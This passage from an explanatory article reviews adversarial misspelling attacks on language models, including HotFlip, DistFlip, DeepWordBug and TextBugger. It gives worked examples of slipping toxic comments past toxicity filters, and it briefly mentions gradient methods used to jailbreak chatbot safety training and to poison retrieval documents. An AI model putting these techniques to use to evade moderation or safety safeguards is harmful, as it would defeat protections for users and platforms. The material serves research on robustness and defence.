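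Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on MTNT and found no clear benefit. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Such posts are hard to translate mostly because of new words, slang, emoticons and shortened forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which is several edits away from the full word. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports some success with noise that imitates social media text, but this also recovered only part of the loss.

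### Translation systems since then

By 2024, large translation models had become much less sensitive to typos, although nobody had trained the open ones specifically to handle them. Peters and Martins compared four systems. OPUS is a family of small, conventional models, each trained from scratch for one language pair. NLLB is Meta's translation model for 202 languages, tested in its 3.3-billion-parameter version. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted to translation, and GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's model at the time.

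They altered between 10% and 100% of the words in a set of test sentences and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source and a reference. They then fitted a straight line to the losses. Its slope gives the number of COMET points that a system would lose if every word had a typo. The results for English to French are typical:

| System | COMET, clean text | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
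|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

The best and worst systems are about one point apart on clean text, but with a swap in every word, OPUS would lose about sixteen times as much as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 did worse when it translated from Korean, where swaps lowered its score by 20.89 points.

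Neither model size alone nor training on many languages explains the improvement. Swaps hurt M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as they hurt OPUS, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB was about as robust as the larger one. Peters and Martins don't determine the cause.

The advantage also appears with real errors, though it is smaller. Peters and Martins took social media posts that people had corrected by hand, translated both versions and compared the estimated quality of the translations. In the English posts, 6.9% of the words had been corrected. When translated into German, the original posts scored lower than the corrected ones by 6.54 points with OPUS, 2.73 with NLLB, 1.74 with Tower and 1.15 with GPT-3.5. Running a neural spelling corrector before translation added more than 40 COMET points to OPUS's score when at least half the words contained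 typos, but it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's.

The remaining errors may be harder to notice. As Peters and Martins added more swaps to French text, the English translations from NLLB and GPT-3.5 stayed fluent but became less accurate. A reader who sees only the translation, like the officers in 2017, has little reason to doubt it.

### Classification and question answering

A classifier or question-answering system can often give the right answer despite a misspelling that would spoil a translation, because the answer may depend on only a few of the words. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared such tasks with translation, using 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families.

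The program MulTypo imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It replaces a letter only with the one to its left or right on the keyboard, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. It puts more errors in longer words and leaves first letters and numbers unchanged. On average, English-speaking raters found 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, but fewer than 5 of 15 sentences with random edits.

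Ten typos per hundred words hardly changed the Qwen models' average score on the classification task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On multiple-choice questions about a short text, the same density lowered their average from above 50% to about 45%. Larger models usually lost less. Averaged over all tasks, the relative loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, but it was 5.7% for both the smallest and the largest Qwen model.

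Zhao and colleagues also tested whether simulated typos do as much damage as real ones. They gave the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model text in English, German, French and Hindi containing random edits, MulTypo errors, or real typos identified from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history.

| Task | Typos per 100 words | Random edits | MulTypo | Wikipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10 | 56.25 | 55.83 | 57.65 |
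| Classification | 70 | 40.67 | 43.20 | 38.80 |
| Question answering | 10 | 74.83 | 76.58 | 73.07 |
| Question answering | 70 | 56.20 | 61.85 | 52.65 |
| Translation | 10 | 35.47 | 35.35 | 35.20 |
| Translation | 70 | 24.21 | 29.68 | 22.47 |

At ten typos per hundred words, the source of the errors made little difference. At seventy, classification accuracy was not far above the 33% expected from guessing, and the Wikipedia errors did the most damage in all three tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe MulTypo's effect as generally between those of random edits and Wikipedia errors, but in their results at this density it did the least damage of the three. Tests with simulated typing errors may therefore underestimate the harm from real ones. However, part of the gap arises because some of the Wikipedia edits replaced a word with one of a different meaning, and no model could recover the original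 by correcting the spelling.

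## How does an attacker with access to the model find the worst character to change?

An attacker with access to the model can use gradients to estimate which change would raise the error most. Ebrahimi and colleagues built the HotFlip attack on this idea. Testing every change would give exact answers, but it would require running the model once for each, and a 200-character news item allows thousands of single substitutions. HotFlip ranks them all after running the model once forwards to get its output and once backwards to get the gradients.

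### The flip vector

The attack needs a measure of how wrong the model is. HotFlip uses the loss $J(x,y)$, where $x$ is the text and $y$ is the right label. For a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. In the Soweto example, that probability was 57%, so the loss was 0.56. After "mood" became "mooP", the model gave Sci/Tech a probability of 95%. That left at most 5% for the right label, so the loss was about 3 or higher.

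The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the text to raise the loss, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to lower it. Because this requires text in numerical form, HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector with one entry for every character in the alphabet $V$. The entry for the character in the text is 1 and all the others are 0. The vector $x_{ij}$ represents the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word.

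Changing character $a$ into character $b$ at that position means lowering one entry from 1 to 0 and raising another from 0 to 1. The flip vector $\vec{v}_{ijb}$ records this. It has $-1$ in the place for $a$, $+1$ in the place for $b$, and 0 everywhere else in the text. Calculus gives an estimate of how the loss responds to a step along any vector, which is the gradient multiplied by that vector, entry by entry, and added up. Let $G_{ij}(c)$ be the gradient at the entry for character $c$ in that position. Since the flip vector has only two entries that aren't 0, almost everything drops out:

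$$J(x+\vec{v}_{ijb},y)-J(x,y)\;\approx\;G_{ij}(b)-G_{ij}(a).$$

The estimated rise in loss from swapping one character for another is the gradient at the new character minus the gradient at the old one. The attacker computes this difference for every position and every possible new character, then chooses the swap with the largest value.

A character that isn't in the text still has a gradient because of how the model's first step works. That step looks up a short vector for each character (25 numbers in the HotFlip classifier). Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, for language models, that looking up a row in a table gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot vector by the whole table. In the multiplication, changing any entry of the one-hot vector slightly changes the result, so every entry has a gradient. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors of the current character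 and its replacement, and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the vector at that position, the estimate becomes $(e_b-e_a)^{T}g$. One backward pass yields $g$ for every position in the text, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

The table works through "mood" with invented gradients.

| Change | Result | Gradient at new character | Gradient at old character | Estimated rise in loss |
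|---|---|---|---|---|
| m to f | food | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| d to P | mooP | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| first o to x | mxod | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The letter "x" has the highest gradient of the new characters, but it replaces an "o" whose gradient is also high, so the gain is small. Changing "m" to "f" has the highest estimate, 0.9, but HotFlip rejects it because it produces "food", which is in the vocabulary. The best permitted change is therefore "d" to "P", with an estimate of 0.7.

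### Insertions, deletions and several edits

HotFlip treats an insertion as a row of substitutions. Putting "!" into "past" to get "pas!t" replaces the "t" in the fourth position with "!" and the blank padding in the fifth with "t". Deleting the "o" of "actor" replaces it with "r" and replaces the old "r" with padding. For an insertion at position $j$ of a word with room for $n$ characters, the estimate adds up all the shifts:

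$$\bigl[G_{ij}(b)-G_{ij}(a)\bigr]+\sum_{k=j+1}^{n}\bigl[G_{ik}(b_k)-G_{ik}(a_k)\bigr],$$

where $a_k$ is the character now at position $k$ and $b_k$ is the one that moves in from the left.

Adding a letter to the front of "doctor" shifts every other letter and counts as seven substitutions, so the estimate for this edit can be large simply because it sums more terms. To compare edits fairly, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each estimate by the length of its vector, $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ substitutions. This correction may not matter much, since they tried two ways of normalising in their later study of translation and found that both had little impact. In that study, they also added swaps of neighbouring letters, which count as two substitutions each.

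One edit is often too few. The simplest way to find several is a greedy search, which applies the best edit, computes new gradients for the changed text, and repeats. However, the best first edit may not belong to the best set of edits. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising partly edited texts at each step and extends all of them. The score of a sequence of three edits $c_1,c_2,c_3$ is

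$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\partial J(x_{k-1})}{\partial c_k},$$

where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_1$ is the text after the first edit, and $x_2$ is the text after the first two.

With a beam of width $b$ and a budget of $r$ edits, HotFlip needs $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. An exhaustive search, which runs the model on every possible change at every step, needs $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$ characters. For a 200-character text, a 96-character alphabet, a beam of ten and eight edits, HotFlip needs about 80 passes in each direction, and the exhaustive search needs about 1.5 million forward passes.

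### How good is the estimate?

Replacing a letter is a full step from 0 to 1, but gradients are exact only for tiny steps. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that this kind of approximation is most accurate close to the starting point. The vectors of two characters can be far apart, and the loss may curve between them, so the true rise in loss can be smaller or larger than the estimate.

In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the estimate on their German test sentences. They applied the substitution with the highest estimate to every word of a sentence, then compared the sum of the estimates with the actual rise in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both measures ordered the sentences identically and 0 would mean no relation. The estimates also varied less than the actual rises. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the estimate is good enough for ranking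 edits. However, their test ranks whole sentences with an edit in every word, while an attacker has to rank single edits within one sentence, so the correlation is only indirect evidence that the estimate works for an attacker.

Later researchers tested single replacements of whole tokens rather than characters. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the gradient identified the best replacement only 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. This is still far better than chance, because a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Cardoso and colleagues used the gradient estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Tokens near the top of this list were hardly more likely to help than those near the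 bottom, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top.

An attacker can therefore do better by using the gradient to shortlist changes and then running the model on each of them. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) did this in *White-to-Black* with a variant called HotFlip+. It needed an average of 3.2 substitutions per comment to change a toxicity classifier's answer, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of ten, but the extra runs made each attack take nearly three times as long. Ebrahimi and colleagues made an improvement that took less computation in the translation study. They sorted the beam by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit, which worked better than adding up estimates alone.

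### Results on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked their news classifier on a tenth of the test items, using beam search with a beam width of ten. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong label at least a threshold probability. With a threshold of 90%, HotFlip still succeeded on more than 90% of the items. With a threshold of 50%, it changed an average of 4.18% of characters. Greedy search did worse than beam search, especially at high thresholds.

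About 80% of the chosen edits were substitutions, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. This may be partly because HotFlip's estimates for insertions and deletions add up several approximations, which leaves more room for error.

The same formula works on a model that takes in whole words, with one-hot vectors over the vocabulary instead of the alphabet. But replacing a word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and didn't change very common words. Under these rules, one or two changes fooled the model on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Misspellings give an attacker many more options, because a reader can often still recognise the original word.

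### Removing or replacing a word in a translation

An attacker may want a particular mistake in a translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that it is much worse to translate "good morning" as "attack them" than as "fish bicycle". They attacked a character-based model of the same design as Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN, trained on the same kind of TED talk transcripts, and got different kinds of mistake by changing the loss:

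| Attack | Aim | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make the whole translation worse | $J(x,y)$ |
| Controlled | Remove the word $t$ from the translation | $J(x,y_t)$ |
| Targeted | Put the word $t'$ in place of $t$ | $-J(x,y_{t'})$ |

The controlled attack uses only the loss on the unwanted word, so the search favours edits that make that word improbable and ignores the rest of the sentence. The minus sign in the targeted attack reverses the direction, because the attacker wants to make the new word more probable. The rest of HotFlip stays the same, including the ban on edits that spell another known word. Without that ban, the search could change the German "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), and "nude" would then be a correct translation.

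In a German sentence about a violin maker and psychotherapist, the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the English translation changed from "therapist" to "psychopath". In a controlled attack, changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" made the model call a woman Rutgers instead of Augustine. The model wasn't a good translator even before the attacks. It had translated "violin maker" as "wizard maker" and moved Auguste's clinic from Frankfurt to France. The examples don't show how easily an attacker could do the same to a stronger system.

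Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how much of the translation survived. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_{adv}$ the one after the attack, and $T_p$ a perfect result in which only the chosen word differs. For a controlled attack, $T_p$ has UNK in that place. An attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T,T_{adv})}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T,T_p)}\geq\alpha.$$

A higher threshold $\alpha$ rules out attacks that ruin the whole sentence to remove one word. Gradients gave a clear advantage over random edits in every kind of goal-directed attack tested. To remove a word from the translation of a German sentence, the white-box attack needed 1.9 character changes on average, compared with 6.5 for random edits. For French the figures were 1.9 and 7.7, and for Czech 1.5 and 5.3. These averages cover only the attempts that removed the word, regardless of what happened to the rest of the translation.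 The white-box attack also ran the model about a quarter as often as the random one, but it took a similar amount of time because it had to run backward passes and sort gradients.

Replacing a word was much harder. The main test used the easiest replacement, the word the model ranked second most likely in that place. When the attacker had to insert the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. One such attack turned "competition" into "throwaway" by changing the German "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". The attacker could change up to 20% of a sentence's characters, enough to destroy a word completely. No reader could recover the original from that string, so this example breaks the usual condition that people can still understand the text.

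Gradients add little when the attacker changes every word just to spoil the translation, as the earlier comparison of German BLEU scores showed. The table breaks those scores down by type of edit.

| Edit in every word | Chosen with gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 4.50 | 6.87 |
| Insertion | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| Deletion | 5.63 | 5.73 |
| Swap | 4.94 | 4.74 |

In German and Czech, random swaps even did slightly more damage than swaps chosen with gradients. The main reason is that a translation model of this kind fails when every word contains an error, whichever error it is, and a score of 5 can't fall much further. A five-letter word also has only four possible swaps, so a random choice is often close to the best one. Gradients helped most with substitutions, where the same word has hundreds of options. The attack also chose each word's edit separately, using gradients computed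 on the unaltered sentence, and those gradients no longer apply once all the other words have changed.

Removing one chosen word with few edits is a different problem, since most edits are in the wrong place. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare attacks by goals like this one. Random editing is a weak baseline, though. An attacker without gradients can check the model's output after each edit and keep the edits that help, so the gap between 1.9 and 6.5 overstates how much access to the model helps.

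### Adversarial training

A developer can use the same gradients for defence. In adversarial training, each round includes new attacks on the current model, labelled with the right answers, so the model learns to resist the edits that fool it. Generating new attacks every round requires a very fast method. Ebrahimi and colleagues used only substitutions, since insertions and deletions take much longer to generate, and changed 20% of the characters at once after a single backward pass. They then tested the classifier with the full beam search.

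| Training | Errors on clean text | Success of HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random substitutions | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits helped most and slightly reduced errors on clean text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Training on random substitutions barely helped. Adding noise to the character vectors, a method from earlier work, produces inputs that correspond to no real text, which may be why training on real misspellings defended the model better.

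Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the difference between the attacks used in training and testing. The model was trained against a quick attack that makes all its changes at once, then tested against a beam search that recomputes the gradients after every change.

Their results for translation look much better. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained models on clean text together with edited text in which every word had one substitution, insertion, deletion or swap. They matched the proportions of the four edits to real misspellings, 70% of which were single edits of these kinds in French and 80% in German. They chose the edits either at random or with gradients, and using gradients made training take about three times as long as usual. They also trained a model on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of scrambling, keyboard typos and natural errors. They trained a final model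 on equal shares of gradient-chosen edits, scrambling and natural errors, and call it the ensemble although it is a single network. The table shows BLEU for French.

| Training | Clean | Natural errors | Random edits | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Scrambling, keyboard and natural errors | 34.55 | 30.74 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
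| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

The model trained on three types of noise scored 7.08 under the white-box attack, and the ensemble scored 30.01. Most of that difference has little to do with gradients, because the model with three types of noise handled these kinds of edit poorly even when they were chosen at random. It scored 12.05 on random edits, 20 points below the ensemble. As Karpukhin and colleagues found, training without deletions and insertions leaves a model poorly prepared for them.

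Another problem with the white-box column is that the attacks didn't all start from clean text. For models trained on noise, Ebrahimi and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the test text before attacking it. They attacked clean text for the ensemble, the model trained on gradient-chosen edits and the model trained only on clean text. They considered this fair because each model was tested on text like its training text, but the noise-trained models had to translate text that had been damaged twice. The gap between 13.60 and 31.94 therefore can't show how much better gradient-chosen edits are than random ones as training material.

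The scores of 30.01 and 31.94 are also likely too favourable, because the test used the same quick, one-shot attack used in training. In the news experiment, where the test attack was stronger, adversarial training left most items open to attack. The translation study did not test the trained models with a beam search, so their robust accuracy could be much lower.

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained the text half of CLIP, a model that matches texts with images and can also sort news items by topic, on character edits chosen by an attack that needs no gradients. The attack tries a space in each of 50 random positions and keeps the position where the loss is highest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On news items with one adversarial edit, this training raised accuracy by 18.7 points,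 from 44.5% to about 63%. Training on random edits raised it by 9.9 points on the same test, so choosing the edits roughly doubled the benefit.

Their results also qualify Ebrahimi and colleagues' explanation for HotFlip's failure. On a smaller CLIP model, the quick attack took 3 seconds for a batch of 128 texts, and a much more thorough one took 118 seconds. Accuracy against the thorough attack was 59.8% after training with the quick attack and 60.2% after training with the thorough one. A weak training attack can therefore be enough when the attacker can make only one edit. HotFlip could make many, and beam search helps more with combining several edits than with choosing one.

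Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary text. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained BERT to classify film reviews despite single-character edits. The attacks' success rate fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2%.

### DistFlip

HotFlip starts its search from scratch for each new text, although edits that work on one toxic comment often work on others. Gil and colleagues trained a second neural network, DistFlip, to predict HotFlip's choices. They built their own toxicity classifier from 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments, then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier scored each one below 15% toxicity. Each edit became a training example containing the text before the edit, the position of the edit and the new character. DistFlip learned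 to predict the position and the character from the text alone.

Once trained, DistFlip needs no gradients or other access to the model it attacks. Its best version changed the classifier's answer after an average of 5.05 substitutions, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten and 56 for random substitutions. It was 39 times as fast as HotFlip with a beam of ten and 19 times as fast as HotFlip with a beam of five. The averages are high because about 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated swear words. For the rest, DistFlip needed fewer than two substitutions.

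Gil and colleagues then tested DistFlip on Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity and whose model isn't public. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier misclassified them, then submitted the results to the API. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67 after five substitutions per comment. In "to be driven away and die", changing the last word to "dke" lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.32. The API's "toxic" label required a score above 0.7, and 42% of the comments lost it. This figure includes comments that only moved into the "uncertain" range between 0.3 and 0.7, so it overstates how many would pass as harmless. The changes hardly affected human judgments. In a separate check, annotators judged 89.8% of the original toxic comments and 87.6% of the attacked ones to be toxic.

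The result shows that keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection if an attacker can train a similar model. Gil and colleagues did not use the API's answers to choose their edits, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

### Why subword tokens get in the way

HotFlip requires a model that takes in one vector per character. A subword model takes in one vector per token, so its gradients estimate the effect of replacing a whole token rather than a letter. Changing a letter can also change the number of tokens. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give the example of "boston", which is one token, and "bosfon", which splits into "bo", "##sf" and "##on". A flip vector can describe a change of value at one position, but this edit turns one position into three and shifts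 every later token.

HotFlip's formula is now used mainly to choose whole tokens, as in the following three examples, where the changes don't have to look like typing errors. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known method for finding prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training, uses the formula to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on a sample of them. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to help build documents that mislead systems that answer questions from retrieved texts. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests it as a defense that alters a model's written reasoning so that a competitor gains less by training on it.

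Liu and colleagues use a subword model's gradients to find misspellings. They split a word into a beginning, a middle and an end, and let the attack replace only the middle pieces. They represent the choice of piece as a set of probabilities, which can change gradually, so that gradient descent can adjust them. Penalties keep each new piece close to the old one in length and appearance, as when "economy" becomes "econ0my". On news items, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, with a total character edit distance of 17.3 per item.

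The method has a built-in flaw, because the tokenizer splits the finished text again and may split it differently. If the attack joins "bo", "sl" and "on", the tokenizer may split "boslon" into "bos" and "lon". This happened to 31.2% of the altered words, although Liu and colleagues report that it caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

A larger drawback is that an attacker may do better without gradients. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared this gradient method on BERT with their own attack, Charmer, which tries character edits and keeps those that most increase the loss. Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of news items, averaging 3.7 edits and about 9 seconds per item. The gradient method succeeded on 86.7%, averaging 15.7 edits and 174 seconds.

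## How does an attacker find the right words to misspell by queries alone?

An attacker who can only submit texts and read the results usually first measures how much each word affects the result, then misspells the most influential words, one after another, until the label changes. Both steps use ordinary queries, so the method also works on a commercial service that keeps its model secret.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The service was terrible" a 95% probability of being negative. The attacker submits it four more times, leaving out a different word each time.

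| Text submitted | Probability of "negative" | Score of the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| The service was terrible | 95% | |
| service was terrible | 94% | 1 |
| The was terrible | 90% | 5 |
| The service terrible | 95% | 0 |
| The service was | 40% | 55 |

"Terrible" has by far the highest score, so the attacker misspells it first. If the classifier rates "The service was terrbile" 45% negative, it now labels the review positive. The attack has taken six queries: one for the original, four for the scores and one for the misspelling. Trying every single-letter edit of all four words would take about 1,200.

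The score measures the effect of removing a whole word, which only approximates the effect of misspelling it. For a word-level model the two effects are nearly the same, because a misspelled word becomes the unknown-word token, UNK. For a subword or character model, a misspelling may still preserve some of the original word's information, so the attacker may have to try several misspellings.

### DeepWordBug

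Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, turned this scheme into an attack called DeepWordBug. They compared four ways of scoring a word. If $F$ is the model's score for its prediction and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the words of the text, the first is the replace-1 score:

$$R(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\mathrm{UNK},x_{i+1},\dots,x_n).$$

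An outside attacker can't submit the UNK symbol itself, but a nonsense string has the same effect on a word model. The head score measures how much the prediction changes when the word joins the words before it, and the tail score does the same with the words after it:

$$H(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_i)-F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$
$$T(x_i)=F(x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n).$$

Each of these ignores half of the context, so the combined score adds them, with a weight $\lambda$ for the tail:

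$$C(x_i)=H(x_i)+\lambda\,T(x_i).$$

The replace-1 score takes $n+1$ queries for a text of $n$ words, and the combined score takes about $2n$.

DeepWordBug then goes down the ranking and makes one random character edit in each word, so "Artist" may become "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". It stops when the total edit distance reaches a budget, which was 30 in the main tests. The published algorithm doesn't check the model's label after each edit, so the second step needs no queries, but it may make many more edits than necessary.

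Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight English datasets. Three are for classifying texts by topic (news items, encyclopedia entries and questions from Yahoo! Answers), four are for predicting the rating of an Amazon or Yelp review, and one consists of spam and ordinary email from Enron. One of the two main target models read whole words and the other read single characters. On the character model, the attack scored characters instead of words and replaced the chosen ones with spaces, as in "ref rm" for "reform". The table gives the accuracy lost as a share of the original accuracy, averaged over the eight datasets.

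| How the attack chose what to edit | Word model | Character model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| By size of gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined score | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The paper reports 16.5% for gradients on the word model, but its accuracy figures give about 21%. Unlike HotFlip, the gradient method used gradients only to choose which words to edit, and Gao and colleagues think the size of a gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance.

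On news items, choosing words by tail score lowered the word model's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, whereas choosing them at random lowered it only to 89.3%. This contrast needs some caution because the items average about 41 words, so thirty edits can change nearly three-quarters of an item under either method. It is surprising that so many random edits lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

It is also unclear whether people could still read texts altered within this budget. Gao and colleagues believe that most readers could, and cite the finding by Rayner's team that jumbled letters slow reading by 11%. But that figure is for swaps of inner letters, and the main tests of DeepWordBug on the word model used random letter substitutions anywhere in the word. One altered Enron email, originally an ordinary message about the Texas gas network, contains the phrase "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte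 caethage curve". After the changes, the model classified the email as spam with near certainty.

Spam filtering also shows that UNK can be informative in itself. About 70% of the unknown words in the Enron data occurred in spam, so almost any misspelling made a message look more like spam, and random edits alone reduced the word model's accuracy by 30%. The attack was therefore better at getting legitimate mail blocked than at getting spam through.

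### TextBugger

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, designed an attack that wastes fewer queries and edits. It splits the document into sentences, submits each one separately, and ignores any that get a different label from the whole document. It then starts with the sentence that gets the document's label with the highest confidence, and scores the words in it by leaving them out one at a time.

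For each important word, TextBugger tries five changes, which Li and colleagues call bugs:

| Bug | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete an inner letter | folish |
| Swap two inner letters | fooilsh |
| Replace a letter with a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Replace the whole word with one of similar meaning | silly |

The attack keeps the edit that most lowers the probability of the correct label. In a negative film review, adding a space inside "weak" and swapping in look-alike characters in two other words changed the rating from Amazon's sentiment service from 100% negative to 89% positive.

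After every change, TextBugger compares the new text with the original. A separate neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of vectors $p$ and $q$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S(p,q)=\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}.$$

The attack succeeds if the label changes while the similarity is above 0.8, and stops if the similarity falls to 0.8 or below. This check tests readability only indirectly, because the encoder may handle a misspelling differently from a person, so Li and colleagues also asked 297 crowd workers to label original and attacked texts. The workers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the attacked texts. They spotted about 30% of the bugs, and found inserted spaces most easily.

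Li and colleagues ran both attacks on ten services and models for sentiment analysis and five for toxic comment detection. The first four rows of the table are for film reviews averaging 216 words, and the last row is for toxic comments.

| Service | DeepWordBug: success | Time per text | TextBugger: success | Time per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 267 s | 70.1% | 33 s | 1.9% |
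| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 691 s | 97.1% | 99 s | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 182 s | 100% | 23 s | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 44 s | 100% | 5 s | 1.2% |
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 400 s | 60.1% | 103 s | 5.6% |

These figures describe the services as they were in 2018. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. The services have changed since then, so the table doesn't show how easily someone could fool them now.

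TextBugger also had advantages in the comparison that have little to do with how it finds important words. DeepWordBug had to make random edits to a fixed 10% of the words, whereas TextBugger could choose the best of five kinds of edit, including replacing the whole word, which is not a misspelling.

TextBugger sometimes needs more changes than this. In tests on emails, tweets, toxic comments and reviews, *ReinforceBug* (2021) found that it altered more than 59% of the words on average. It also altered nearly 98% of the web addresses in the Twitter data. A misspelled address no longer works, so these successes don't help an attacker who wants people to follow a link. *ReinforceBug* therefore considers the attack's success rate an overestimate.

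### Confidence scores and query counts

Both attacks use confidence scores, but TextBugger relies on them at more points.

| | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Use of confidence scores | Ranking words | Ordering sentences, ranking words, choosing bugs |
| Queries for scoring | $n+1$ to about $2n$ | One per sentence, then one per word in the sentences it reaches |
| Queries for editing | None | Up to five per word |
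| Stopping point | Budget runs out | Label changes or similarity falls too low |

Li and colleagues report running time in seconds, not queries, but a rough query count explains most of the difference. For a review of 216 words in ten sentences, DeepWordBug needs between 217 and about 430 queries to score every word. TextBugger needs one query for the whole review, ten for the sentences and about 22 for the words of the first sentence. If it then has to change four words, as it did on average against Google's sentiment service, it needs another twenty, for a total of a little over fifty. The saving shrinks if changing the first sentence isn't enough, and it disappears for one-sentence texts.

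### How much does word scoring add?

Choosing words at random worked very badly in both studies. When Li and colleagues changed a random 10% of the words in film reviews, they fooled their own models at most 2.7% of the time, compared with at least 80% for the gradient-based version of TextBugger. But neither these random attacks nor those in the translation tests checked whether an edit had helped.

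*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) made a fairer comparison on BERT, using two versions of an attack that differed only in whether they took words in order of importance or in random order. Both tried every permitted replacement for a word and kept the one that did the most damage. The replacements were words of similar meaning, so the results apply only indirectly to misspellings.

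| Reviews and source of replacements | By importance: success | Queries | Random order: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, HowNet dictionary | 92.3% | 344 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Yelp, WordNet dictionary | 55.3% | 232 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Yelp, similar word vectors | 33.2% | 187 | 29.9% | 61 |
| Short film reviews, similar word vectors | 17.8% | 28 | 17.6% | 12 |

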